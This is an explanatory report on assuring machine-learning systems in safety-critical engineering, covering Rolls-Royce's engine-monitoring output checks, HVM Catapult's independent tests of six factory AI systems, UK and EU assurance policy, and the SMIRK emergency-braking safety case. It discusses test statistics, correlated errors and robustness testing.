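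Point 17 requires the system to keep processing stored or artificial data for which the firm already has approved answers. Glazier says the engine system works through half a million flights every 12 minutes and the firm knows the answer to ten decimal places. Rolls-Royce can monitor 6,000 to 8,000 real flights a day, according to *Trusting artificial intelligence for good*, a company speech by Warren East, so each 12-minute run covers two to three months of real traffic.

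Glazier argues that a malfunctioning system would almost never give the right answer to ten decimal places. That is true of a fault that scrambles the numbers, since a random result would match ten decimals about once in ten billion attempts. The test should quickly expose a corrupted file, a failing processor or a software update that alters the arithmetic. But it can miss the many faults that affect only certain inputs. For example, if an error arises only above a temperature that none of the stored flights reached, all half a million answers will still match.

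The approved answers must come from an earlier calculation, because no sensor or inspection can measure an engine's condition to ten decimal places. A match therefore shows that the computer still does what it did when someone approved those answers, but not that the earlier calculation described the engines correctly.

Suppose Rolls-Royce introduces an engine that runs hotter than its predecessors, and the stored flights all come from older engines. The model could reproduce every stored answer and still class a failing new engine as healthy. Repeating the run does not help, because each run uses the same half a million flights. At 120 runs a day the system processes 60 million flights, but the repeats do not count as new trials under the rule of three.

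*Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG Engines* (2023), an order from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, shows how an unchanged calculation can become unacceptable. It required operators of Trent 1000 engines to adopt more restrictive limits, including updated part lives and data files for Direct Accumulation Count. It replaced a 2021 order that had also required new files. The FAA did not explain what was wrong with the old files, but it warned that failure to act could lead to the loss of an aeroplane. A known-answer test whose approved answers came from the old files would have kept passing until someone replaced them.

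Point 18 is the only one of the five checks that can test whether the model judges a new flight correctly. It requires a completely independent method, which the firm has already approved and which can be a person, to assess a proportion of the same data. If the model classifies the new, hotter engine as healthy and an experienced engineer disagrees, the firm learns about a fault that the stored flights could not reveal. The check misses any error outside the sample and any error that both methods make.

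The check in point 19 is a count of the assessments, to make sure the right number took place. If 7,000 flights landed and the system assessed 6,990, ten are missing. This check is especially important for part life, which is a running total, because a missing flight makes a part look newer than it is. At Neos, an Italian airline, the company that transfers the data runs a similar check and asks the airline about any missing flights. A count alone would not reveal that the system had assessed one flight twice and skipped another. Matching flight numbers would reveal this, but neither method would detect an incorrect assessment.

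The checksum in point 20 would catch a reading that interference changed on its way from the aircraft. It wouldn't catch an error from a faulty temperature sensor that reads 30 degrees too low, because the wrong reading would arrive unchanged.

### How much a small sample finds

Rolls-Royce originally required the independent method to assess "the same data". Version 2.0 requires it to assess only "a proportion" and does not specify how large.

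Suppose the system produces 10,000 outputs, ten of them are wrong, and the firm re-assesses a random 5%. Each wrong output has a 95% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all ten escape is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The 40% chance holds only if the independent method recognises every wrong output it examines. Even then, the firm will probably find no errors and may conclude that all the outputs are correct. To raise the chance to 95%, it would have to re-assess about 26% of the outputs. Under the 2020 wording, it would have re-assessed all 10,000 and found all ten errors.

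A small sample is more likely to catch a fault that persists or is common. If ten in every 10,000 outputs continue to be wrong, the chance of having caught at least one rises to about 95% after six batches. If 100 outputs in a single batch are wrong, the chance is above 99%. This may be good enough for engine monitoring, since engineers can correct the model once they notice a pattern and the engines have other inspections in the meantime. It is less reassuring for part life, because finding one wrong record does not correct the other nine.

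How the firm chooses the sample also matters. If all ten errors concern one engine, and the firm picks 5% of engines and re-assesses everything about them, its chance of finding any of the errors is 5%. A better plan would sample more heavily from new engine types and unusual routes, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

### When two methods make the same mistake

The calculation's main assumption is that the second method will recognise the first one's errors. The best-known test of that assumption, cited by Butler and Finelli, is Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Knight and Leveson tested a proposal to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions together and accept the majority's answer. Some engineers also wanted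 to use two versions to test each other, treating an output as correct whenever both agreed.

Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers compared its results on a million inputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

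Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the 1,255 inputs.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts. Another possibility is that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

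The experiment covered one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless.

A recent repeat, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports both parts of that conclusion. AI coding agents given the same specification produced 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many contained the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because a vote cannot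 correct an error that most of the programs share.

Learned models can have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. The rates it reports do not apply to Rolls-Royce, because engine data are very different from text, but the finding shows that a separately trained model is not automatically an independent check.

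Rolls-Royce has a specific reason to worry about this, because its anomaly model learned partly from the 155 older algorithms. Those algorithms are also an obvious choice for the independent method, since the firm has used them for years and Glazier describes the check as running the same data through different algorithms. If the older algorithms overlook a type of wear, the model may have learned to overlook it too, and the two will agree. In the sampling example, if the second method makes five of the same ten errors, the chance of catching any error falls from 40% to 23%. If it makes all ten, the chance is zero, even if the firm re-assesses every output.

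Both methods also use the same data, so a faulty sensor will cause errors in both. A mechanic's findings on opening the engine are more independent. Swallow says that airlines used to send only a summary of maintenance work, but that the firm now receives details of what they did and what worked. Rolls-Royce could use those records to check past outputs, although the records arrive late and mostly cover engines that someone had a reason to open.

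The firm also needs a rule for when the two methods disagree. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system in which two programs operate the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ too much, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. For part life, a cautious rule would be to record the higher figure until an engineer resolves the difference.

### The case for checking only outputs

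East's speech contains the best defence of the five checks. He said regulators were moving towards "opening the black box". He argued that this would expose trade secrets, be hard for regulators to do, and provide only a snapshot of an algorithm that keeps changing. By contrast, a firm can repeat its output checks every few minutes at comparatively little cost.

Much of this is persuasive, since last year's inspection may not apply to this year's model. The sense check, the independent assessment, the count and the checksum still work when the model changes, and none requires the firm to disclose how the model works. They also run on real flights, so they can detect drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as engines or operating conditions change.

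The known-answer test fits this defence less well. A model that keeps learning will almost certainly give slightly different results after each update, so a comparison to ten decimal places will fail even if the update was an improvement. Either the test covers a part of the system that does not change, or someone must approve new answers after every update. In the second case, the test's reliability depends mainly on that approval, because a mistake in the new model could become the answer that the system must match from then on. Rolls-Royce does not say which it does.

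Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to keep an algorithm private, but the firm could publish how often its model misses a known fault without revealing how the model works. A failed check also does not identify the cause, so the firm's engineers will sometimes have to examine the model anyway.

### The route to certification

Albini and Santaniemi report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has approved Direct Accumulation Count as part of managing the engine. Neos also needed technical clearance from Rolls-Royce, approval from the Italian authority and its own internal approval. Before Neos could rely on the count, Rolls-Royce spent some months building a profile of how the airline used its engines, and in 2022 some parts were still on the old system of one cycle per flight. The calculation was introduced carefully, but its approval does not show that a regulator has accepted a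 learned model, or that the five checks played any part.

Glazier's plans extend to AI that makes safety-critical decisions without a person, and his five unpublished frameworks are meant for such systems. He told UNSW Business School that he had discussed the work with the Ministry of Defence and three regulators, which he did not name, and that the regulators were very positive. Their encouragement falls well short of approval, which would require a regulator to accept specific evidence for a specific system.

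His MIT Technology Review biography describes QA4AI only as "proposed" for such applications, and credits him with a complete assurance process for safety-critical AI. The AI Summit London's *AI in Aerospace* (2024) billed his talk as covering the governance of safety-critical AI in aerospace, nuclear power and defence.

Rolls-Royce has not explained whether QA4AI is one of the five frameworks or a name for the whole set. It has not announced a certificate for a fully autonomous safety-critical system that relies on the frameworks. For the five output checks on its engines, it has not published what share of the data it re-assesses, which independent method it uses, or how many faults the checks have found and missed.

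## Independent tests of six factory AI systems in the United Kingdom

At Rolls-Royce, the project team fills in the checklist and the firm's own reviewer approves it. Testers from outside the firm have less reason to be lenient. In spring 2026, the High Value Manufacturing (HVM) Catapult, a British network of manufacturing research centres, published *Trustworthy AI adoption*, in which six centres each describe independent tests of one industrial AI system. The centres found none of the six systems ready for production as it stood, although some had scored well on the most obvious test.

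### What the centres tested

The centres based their tests on an earlier guide, the Manufacturing Technology Centre's *Trustworthy AI Framework* (2024). Performance tests measure how often a system gives the right answer. In explanation tests, the centres look for the parts of the input that led to the answer, because a model can get the right answer by relying on a coincidence, such as a background that appeared in every picture of a defect. To test robustness, they degrade the input with noise, missing readings or different lighting, or alter it to fool the model. To test repeatability, they run the same input several times and compare the answers. They also check whether an outsider could learn from the documentation what the system is for and where it stops working.

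Most tests produce a percentage and one of three verdicts. Roughly, "maintain" means the component can stay as it is, "monitor" means it is promising but needs watching or more work, and "address" means the developers must fix it.

Two of the explanation tests use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. Suppose a detector reports a confidence of 0.9 that a picture contains a bolt, and a tester divides the picture into the bolt and the background, a workbench. With both parts blanked out, the confidence is 0.1. With only the bolt visible it is 0.7, and with only the background visible it is 0.2. Adding the bolt to a blank picture raises the confidence by 0.6, and adding it to the background raises it by 0.7, so the bolt's credit is the average, 0.65. The same calculation gives the background 0.15. Together the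 credits account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. If the background had most of the credit, the detector would be relying mainly on the workbench to identify the bolt.

### The Thales bolt detector

Thales, the French aerospace and defence company, wanted to catch mistakes as workers assembled products made in small numbers and many versions. A missing bolt in such a product could endanger lives, and manual inspection often misses errors as they happen. Thales developed a detector with the National Manufacturing Institute Scotland, the Catapult centre that then tested it. A depth camera films the assembly at up to 100 frames per second, and a neural network on a small computer nearby finds the bolts and checks that they are in place.

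The detector's mean average precision was 81.9%. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the box marking the bolt's true position was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. HVM Catapult does not say what score the task requires, so a reader cannot tell whether 81.9% would be good enough even in perfect conditions.

The detector got full marks for explanation. The parts of each image with SHAP values above 0.65 corresponded closely to the bolts, so the network was relying on the bolts and not on something else in the image, which would have been a serious fault. This doesn't show that the network will still detect the bolts when the image changes.

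The testers next found that the detector's performance varied with the kind of image. It dropped by 83% in bright light, 26% in overexposed images, 28% in images of normal contrast and 98% in images of normal sharpness. If these drops are relative to the 81.9% score, the detector scored about 14% in bright light and less than 2% on images of normal sharpness.

The last result is odd, because a detector should do best on normal images. The training images may have been unusually blurred or unusually sharp, and therefore unlike the normal test images. Or there may have been so few normal test images that one or two failures could produce a very large percentage. HVM Catapult does not explain the result, and Thales would need to know the cause before deciding whether to retrain the network, adjust the camera or repeat the test.

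The overall score for the test across conditions was still 81%. Performance averaged only about 41% of normal in the four conditions where it dropped, so either the detector did well in many other conditions or the 81% measures something else. A manager who saw only the 81% score would not know that ordinary daylight from a window might disable the system.

The documentation scored 90%, but it did not state the range of lighting, the exposure limits or the contrast that the detector needs, which are part of its operating domain. Without these limits, an operator cannot tell when to stop relying on the detector, and a safety engineer cannot tell whether the test images represent the factory. They are probably the most important facts the document could contain for this system, so deducting only 10% for leaving them out gives them too little weight.

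The testers also attacked the detector. It withstood random noise and small altered patches but was more vulnerable to two methods called C&W and PGD, which use the network's own calculations to find tiny changes to the image that will mislead it. C&W cut accuracy by 66.7%, and PGD cut it by between 33.3% and 66.7%. Using either method directly requires detailed knowledge of the network and a way to alter the camera's images. Someone with that much access to a defence factory could probably do harm more easily in other ways, so the lighting problem is more urgent.

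HVM Catapult concluded that the system was not safe for production without significant improvements. It recommended retraining the system on the full range of lighting, sharpness, exposure and contrast, with a target of more than 95% consistency, and documenting its limits and known failures. It also recommended keeping a person involved in decisions and adding a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism to check for a steady loss of accuracy in use. The monitor would be useful even after retraining, since factories change their lamps and cameras get dirty.

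### A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language

The Manufacturing Technology Centre tested a mobile robot for remote inspections in industries such as construction and rail, where inspectors may have to work in dangerous places. The operator gives an instruction through a web page, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns it into commands for the robot.

The system produced the correct output for 88% of valid commands. It scored 81% for safely handling invalid or nonsensical commands and 65% on the consistency test, which measured whether its responses stayed stable when conditions varied. It scored 17% on unclear or unusually phrased commands, and the testers expected it to struggle with dialects and imperfect grammar. HVM Catapult's recommendations cite a 35% error rate on valid commands, which contradicts the 88% score and seems to come from the consistency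 test.

Even 88% is low for a robot that has to follow a series of commands. If an inspection takes ten commands and errors are independent, the chance of completing it without an error is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. To complete 95% of such inspections without an error, the robot would need to get about 99.5% of commands right. The recommended target of 95% consistency would still leave many mistakes for the operator to catch.

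A language model makes assurance harder because nobody can list all the possible inputs. Engineers can describe the conditions that affect a bolt detector, such as light and camera angle, and test across them. But people can phrase an instruction in countless ways, and a sentence that is clear to one person may be ambiguous to another. "Check the left side" could mean the robot's left or the operator's. The safest response is often to ask a question, so testers must decide beforehand which commands the robot should obey, refuse or query. HVM Catapult does not explain how its testers made these decisions, although the 17% score depends on them.

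Language models also often choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different actions. Many firms rent a model from a supplier. If the supplier replaces it with a new version, the firm's test results describe a model it no longer uses. HVM Catapult does not name the robot's language model or give the date of the tests. Language models have improved so quickly that a newer one might handle ambiguous commands much better, but the firm would have to repeat the tests to find out.

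The scores count all errors equally, whereas a hazard analysis would separate them by severity. A robot that fails to move when told to photograph a beam wastes time, but one that drives towards a worker could kill someone. The 81% for invalid commands is hard to interpret because the other 19% could be harmless camera movements or dangerous movements of the robot itself.

Until the system improves, the Catapult wants an operator to supervise or approve every command. This works best if the operator sees the exact movement the robot is about to make, since the original sentence will look fine to the person who wrote it. The Catapult also recommends restricting operators to a controlled vocabulary, which is less convenient than ordinary language but gives engineers a list of inputs they can test. A firm could also add a conventional safety system that stops the robot near people whatever command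 the language model sends, so that the model's mistakes would cause delays more often than injuries.

### Four other systems and what a single score hid

The Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre examined a model that looks for defects in woven composite fabric, a material used in aircraft, cars and wind turbines. Images of defects are scarce, so the model learns only what normal fabric looks like and flags anything different. It scored 96% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective image receives a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound one. AUROC does not measure the share of defects caught. At that score, a firm might set the alarm to catch about 90% of defective images and wrongly flag about 10% of sound ones. If one image in 1,000 showed a defect, operators would then see more than 100 false alarms for every real one.

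The model did worse, at about 81%, when testers compared the areas it marked with the real defects. It may have been reacting to something else in the picture, or its markings may have been imprecise. The testers allowed for the first possibility and recommended that a person check the marked area. The model also performed poorly on new kinds of normal fabric, so an ordinary change of material could have caused many false alarms and stopped production.

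The National Composites Centre's model uses ultrasonic signals to find flaws inside composite parts and estimate their depth. An explanation test showed that the parts of the signal that influenced the model matched the peaks that real defects produce, and the developers kept good records of each version. But the model failed on any material other than the composite it was trained on. It had learned a sensible rule for that composite, and the explanation test could not reveal that the rule did not apply to other materials.

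WMG, at the University of Warwick, worked on a model that estimates the thickness of battery electrodes as rollers press them. The model typically takes 10.5 milliseconds per reading, which is fast enough for a line moving at 100 metres a minute, where the electrode advances about 18 millimetres between readings. It scored 100% in a functional test that included giving the same output under controlled conditions. But it scored 20% for repeatability, because identical inputs produced answers with a spread about as large as their average. On an electrode 100 micrometres thick, that would mean a spread of about 100 micrometres, which is hard to reconcile with the model's reported typical error of 5.74 micrometres.

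The testers suggest several causes, including rounding differences and dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout is the more likely explanation because rounding usually causes only tiny differences. Developers can normally turn dropout off with a simple change. An accuracy test that ran each input once would not have revealed the fault.

The fourth system predicts the results of firing materials in high-temperature furnaces. It uses federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model without showing each other their data. The Centre for Process Innovation scored it for explanation, record-keeping and resistance to attacks. The main reason not to use the system is its prediction error of 35% to 46%, which the centre gives only in its recommendations, not in its results table. The centre wants the error below 15% to 20% before anyone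 uses the model in production.

The outside tests were valuable mainly because they changed the conditions. Most of the faults in the six systems appeared only when testers changed the input or repeated it. Developers usually calculate accuracy on examples set aside from the collection they used for training, so the camera and material are the same and the lighting is similar. A model can score highly on such a test and then fail as soon as the factory changes supplier.

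### How far to trust the results

HVM Catapult does not state how many images, commands or signals the testers used to calculate the scores. The fewer they used, the less precise the scores are. If the robot carried out 22 of 25 commands correctly, its score would be 88%, but its true success rate could plausibly lie between 70% and 96%. If it carried out 220 of 250, the range would narrow to between 83% and 91%.

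Some samples may have been much smaller. The attacks on the bolt detector caused drops of 33.3% and 66.7%, or one third and two thirds, as a test on three images could. A larger test could give the same figures, so this is only a suspicion. But if the testers used three images, the detector's perfect score against random noise would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

The missing numbers weaken the good results more than the bad ones. A few clear failures in ordinary conditions are enough to show that a system isn't ready, but by the rule of three, it takes many more tests to show that a system rarely fails. The decision to keep the bolt detector out of production is therefore easier to defend than the "maintain" verdicts.

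It is also unclear how the testers turned scores into verdicts, as these examples show.

| System | What the centre tested | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode model | Explanation of outputs | 95% | Maintain |
| Fabric model | Recognising defective images | 96% | Monitor |
| Inspection robot | Handling invalid commands | 81% | Monitor |
| Bolt detector | Performance in different conditions | 81% | Address |
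| Furnace model | Records and version control | 66% | Monitor |
| Bolt detector | Resistance to attacks | 71% | Address |
| Electrode model | Degraded or missing data | 50% | Monitor |
| Furnace model | Resistance to corrupted data | 50% | Address |

Limits can reasonably differ between systems, but HVM Catapult publishes no pass marks, so a developer cannot tell what would have earned a better verdict. Rolls-Royce's checklist has the same gap. The electrode model's 50% is especially doubtful because it averages two kinds of result. The model coped well with sensor noise but failed severely when ultrasound readings were missing, and averaging made this serious fault look moderate.

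The financial claims are even weaker. HVM Catapult says that testing the bolt detector saved £200,000 to £300,000, but does not show the calculation. For the electrode model, it estimates savings of €250 million to €350 million per battery factory over two years, assuming that scrap falls from 30% to 10%. None of the tests measured scrap, and a model that gives different readings for the same electrode will not reduce it.

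The testers were also not fully independent. The Scottish institute helped to develop the bolt detector, and the Centre for Process Innovation calls the furnace models "our" models. HVM Catapult offers testing to businesses and ends its case studies by inviting them to get in touch. It therefore benefits if readers believe that outside testing is indispensable, and publishing bad results supports that belief. Still, the centres deserve some credit for publishing failures in systems they had helped to build, which firms rarely do.

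### British policy on outside testing

The British government wants the market for AI assurance to grow. In its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies working in AI assurance in the UK. It valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and predicted that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to the use of AI. Specialist third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market. According to a summary by Wired-Gov, the department also acknowledges in the roadmap that the quality of what assurance companies sell is unclear.

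The roadmap set out four actions, listed in techUK's *One year on* (2026), a progress report from the technology trade association. The government would develop a skills framework, work out what information testers need from developers, set up an innovation fund, and bring together a consortium to professionalise the market. None of these actions requires manufacturers to have their systems tested. The consortium began work in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, and certification for AI auditors will probably follow. In September 2026 the field still had no agreed standard of competence and no professional body to enforce one.

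A tester who receives only the finished product cannot check the training data or find out why a model fails. An Imperial College London study of assurance in defence and security lists unequal information and barriers to sharing it among the limits on the market. The Scottish institute presumably knew the bolt detector well because it had helped to build it, but this also made the institute less independent. With clear rules on what developers must show outside testers, a firm could hire a tester with no stake in the product.

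The government gave the innovation fund £11 million, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). The fund's main project is the Centre for AI Measurement, which the government announced in January 2026. The centre is run by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is responsible for the country's measurement standards. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November, lists aims that include defining what a test measures, calculating its uncertainty and making results comparable. Similarly, Crick (2026) writes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that to judge a test, a prospective user needs to know its conditions, its uncertainty and how far the results apply elsewhere. The Catapult's case studies would have been much more useful with that information.

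The people who shape this policy overlap with those who would carry out the tests. Chris Dungey, the Catapult's chief technology officer, wrote the foreword to the case studies and is also the government's AI champion for advanced manufacturing. In that second role, he proposed in *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) that government and industry jointly fund a programme that includes industrial AI validation, and he named the Catapult among the organisations that could deliver it. The laboratory's chief executive is a director of the Catapult, and the two organisations are partners in the validation network described in HVM Catapult's *Unlocking the full potential of AI adoption* (2025). Such overlap is common in a small field and does not make the test results wrong, but it makes publishing the sample sizes and calculations more important, so that people outside the group can check them.

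Private services are growing too. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that the British Standards Institution (BSI) introduced schemes in October 2026 that cover language model performance and product risk management. These are separate from the certificates for the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard that UKAS, the national accreditation body, has approved BSI to issue.

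A test result can also go out of date. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) calls for continuous monitoring instead of one-off assessments, and for evidence that suppliers can reuse with several buyers. The two are difficult to combine for the fabric model, which needs retraining when the normal material changes. Evidence gathered in one factory may therefore not apply in another, or in the same factory a month later.

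### What EU law will require of machinery

British manufacturers that sell machinery in the European Union will face a stricter rule. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and, according to the European Parliament, makes outside assessment compulsory for six categories of product. Some are purely mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles, but one consists of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. This could include a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a press when someone reaches into it. According to Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation*, a second category covers machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers cannot certify products in either category themselves and must use a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess them.

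"Self-evolving" has two possible readings. The narrow reading covers only models that continue to learn after the customer starts using them. Intertek (2025), a testing company, describes a broader reading in which training itself counts as evolving, so the rule covers a model even if it never changes again. Most machine-learning safety components would then need outside assessment. Testing companies would gain business from the broader reading, but it has a sound technical basis, because the Catapult's systems could fail in unexpected ways without continuing to learn.

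Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess its conformity again, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update*. A firm that retrains a safety component after sale will therefore need to work out whether the new model changes the risk to people.

The duty to have high-risk AI in machinery assessed will take effect before the detailed requirements for it, so notified bodies may have to assess learned safety components for up to 18 months before those requirements apply. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes the changes that the EU made in July 2026, which remove machinery from the direct application of the AI Act and require the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery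 standards for high-risk AI are available, manufacturers can rely on the relevant standards under the AI Act.

Whether a component needs the compulsory assessment depends on what it does in the machine. The bolt detector would probably not need it, because it checks a product and does not protect the people around a machine, even though a missed bolt could later cause a fatal accident. The inspection robot's language model would probably not need it either, if a separate, conventional system kept the robot away from people.

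## A complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system

Unlike the Catapult's testers, who reported scores for each system, a developer who writes a safety case has to argue that the results show the system is safe. Few firms publish their safety cases, so one of the most useful to study is the one for SMIRK, a research demonstrator that brakes a simulated car when a pedestrian is in its way. RISE, a Swedish research institute, built SMIRK with four engineering companies.

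In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) set out the whole safety argument and released the software, the test results and 185 gigabytes of images and data. SMIRK's neural network is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current detectors can do. But outsiders can follow a hazard from the first workshop to the last test and check the calculations.

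### The six stages of AMLAS

The SMIRK team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for building the safety case for a single machine-learning component. The stop-sign detector described earlier is York's worked example of the method. The version of AMLAS that Paterson and colleagues published in 2025 has 18 activities in six stages, which developers carry out while they develop the model.

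| Stage | What the team does | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the system, its surroundings and the component's job, and decides which safety requirements the component must meet | System, environment and component descriptions; the component's safety requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness, and checks that they still express the safety need | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results |
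| 3. Data | Specifies relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, then produces separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Data requirements and their justification; data generation log; validation results |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, tests them on the internal data and chooses one | Model development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Has people independent of the developers test the chosen model on data it has never met | Verification results; justification of the data |
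| 6. Deployment | Checks the model on its real hardware and inside the whole system, and plans how to monitor it | Assumptions log; platform validation report; integration test plan and results |

The team ends each stage by filling in a ready-made argument diagram, and the six diagrams together form the safety case. After a bad result, the team returns to an earlier stage. For example, if verification shows that the model fails in certain conditions, the team may have to revise the robustness requirements and collect more data.

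The development log matters because many training choices can't be seen in the finished model. For example, a team might save computing time by starting from a network trained for a self-driving truck, and it should then explain in the log why the truck's surroundings were similar enough. Often several candidate models meet every requirement, and the team has to record why it chose, say, one with slightly fewer missed signs over one with slightly fewer false alarms.

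Deploying the model may require simplifying it and rounding its weights to fit the vehicle's small computer. This can invalidate earlier test results, so the team has to repeat its tests on that hardware. New hazards can also appear in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Its developers had not anticipated this hazard during design and had to return to the hazard analysis from stage 1.

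AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, rather than generative models such as chatbots. Lee and colleagues argue that generative models fit badly into a classical safety case because it starts from a specification of what the system should do, whereas developers discover what a generative model can do after training it. AMLAS also covers only the machine-learning component, so a carmaker needs other methods for the rest of the vehicle.

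### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If the system calculates that the car will hit one in less than four seconds, it sends the latest camera image to a neural network that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. The software then checks whether the image resembles the training data and whether the result is physically plausible. A pedestrian floating above the ground, for example, would be implausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full power.

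The team deliberately kept the operating domain very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

In a hazard analysis workshop, representatives of all the partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might instead brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot prevent it.

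### Following ghost braking through the records

SMIRK's top safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To meet the "only if" condition, the team required the component to reject false detections of things unlike its training data. They then set a limit of 0.1% per image on false positives within 80 metres.

A false positive here is any box that overlaps a pedestrian's true position by less than half, using the same overlap measure that the Catapult used for bolts. This includes a box round a traffic cone and also a badly fitting box round a real person, for whom the car should brake. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggled with this definition, and they recommend training staff in what the figures mean.

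The limit led to requirements for the data. Objects other than pedestrians had to be types that might appear in the operating domain, and the team chose five plain shapes from the simulator's catalogue. It used cylinders in development, spheres and cones in internal testing, and cubes and pyramids in verification. It divided eight human figures in the same way, so the network trained on only three of them. The tests were demanding because they used no figure or shape that had appeared in training.

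The network gives each box a confidence score, and SMIRK ignores boxes below a cut-off. The team set the cut-off at 0.448 to keep false positives within the 0.1% limit on a held-back part of the development data. But on the internal test data, the network produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images, or 0.42%, more than four times the limit. Nearly all of them were cones and spheres.

The 0.42% figure understates the failure, because about 101,500 of those images contained a pedestrian and so could hardly cause ghost braking. About 430 of the false positives came from the other 4,100 or so images, so the network reported a pedestrian in about 10% of the images that had none.

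The project had planned from the start to add out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data so that the system can reject the model's answer. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses the contents of a box to about 3% of their original size and then reconstructs them. It learns to reconstruct the kinds of picture in its training data well, but a picture of a cone comes out more distorted. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection.

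With this check in place, false positives on the internal test data fell from 444 to 13, or 0.012%, and SMIRK met the limit. The autoencoder rejected every cone and sphere. The remaining 13 false positives were badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians.

The pass warrants caution. The check is switched off for objects less than 10 metres away, because at that range the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people. The team first tried giving the autoencoder the whole camera image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but not for rejecting shapes. Switching to boxes therefore gave up a possible warning that the car had left its operating domain. The cones and spheres also came from only 40 simulated crossings. If each crossing counts as one trial, 40 successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 7%.

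Real roads also have deer, dustbins and blowing plastic bags. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenes contain only what someone put there, and that this limits the value of their non-pedestrian examples.

### Where the pass marks came from

Borg and colleagues say the 0.1% limit was inspired by earlier research on supervisors for neural networks, which are checks that monitor a network's inputs and outputs. It was not based on an acceptable rate of ghost braking. At ten images a second, an object that stays in view for four seconds appears in 40 images, and one image can be enough to make SMIRK brake. A system with a 0.1% error rate on such images might therefore brake for as many as 4% of the harmless objects its radar flagged. Whether drivers could tolerate that depends on how often the radar would flag a harmless object on a real road, which the safety case does not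 estimate.

The requirement to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy has an even weaker basis, because the team took the figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team says it then validated the figure by experiment, but an experiment can show that SMIRK reaches 93%, not that 93% is safe. By contrast, the team checked the four-second trigger against the car's braking distances, and a reviewer can examine that reasoning.

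Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise safety measures as an open question for AMLAS. The method requires a team to record and justify its pass marks, but the team can meet this requirement by copying a number from someone else's example.

### What the autoencoder cost

Engineers from Infotiv, a partner that had not helped develop the model, tested it on the verification data. Without the autoencoder, SMIRK's false-positive rate was 0.21%, again above the limit. Adding the autoencoder reduced the rate to 0.015%, and Infotiv concluded in its report that SMIRK met every requirement.

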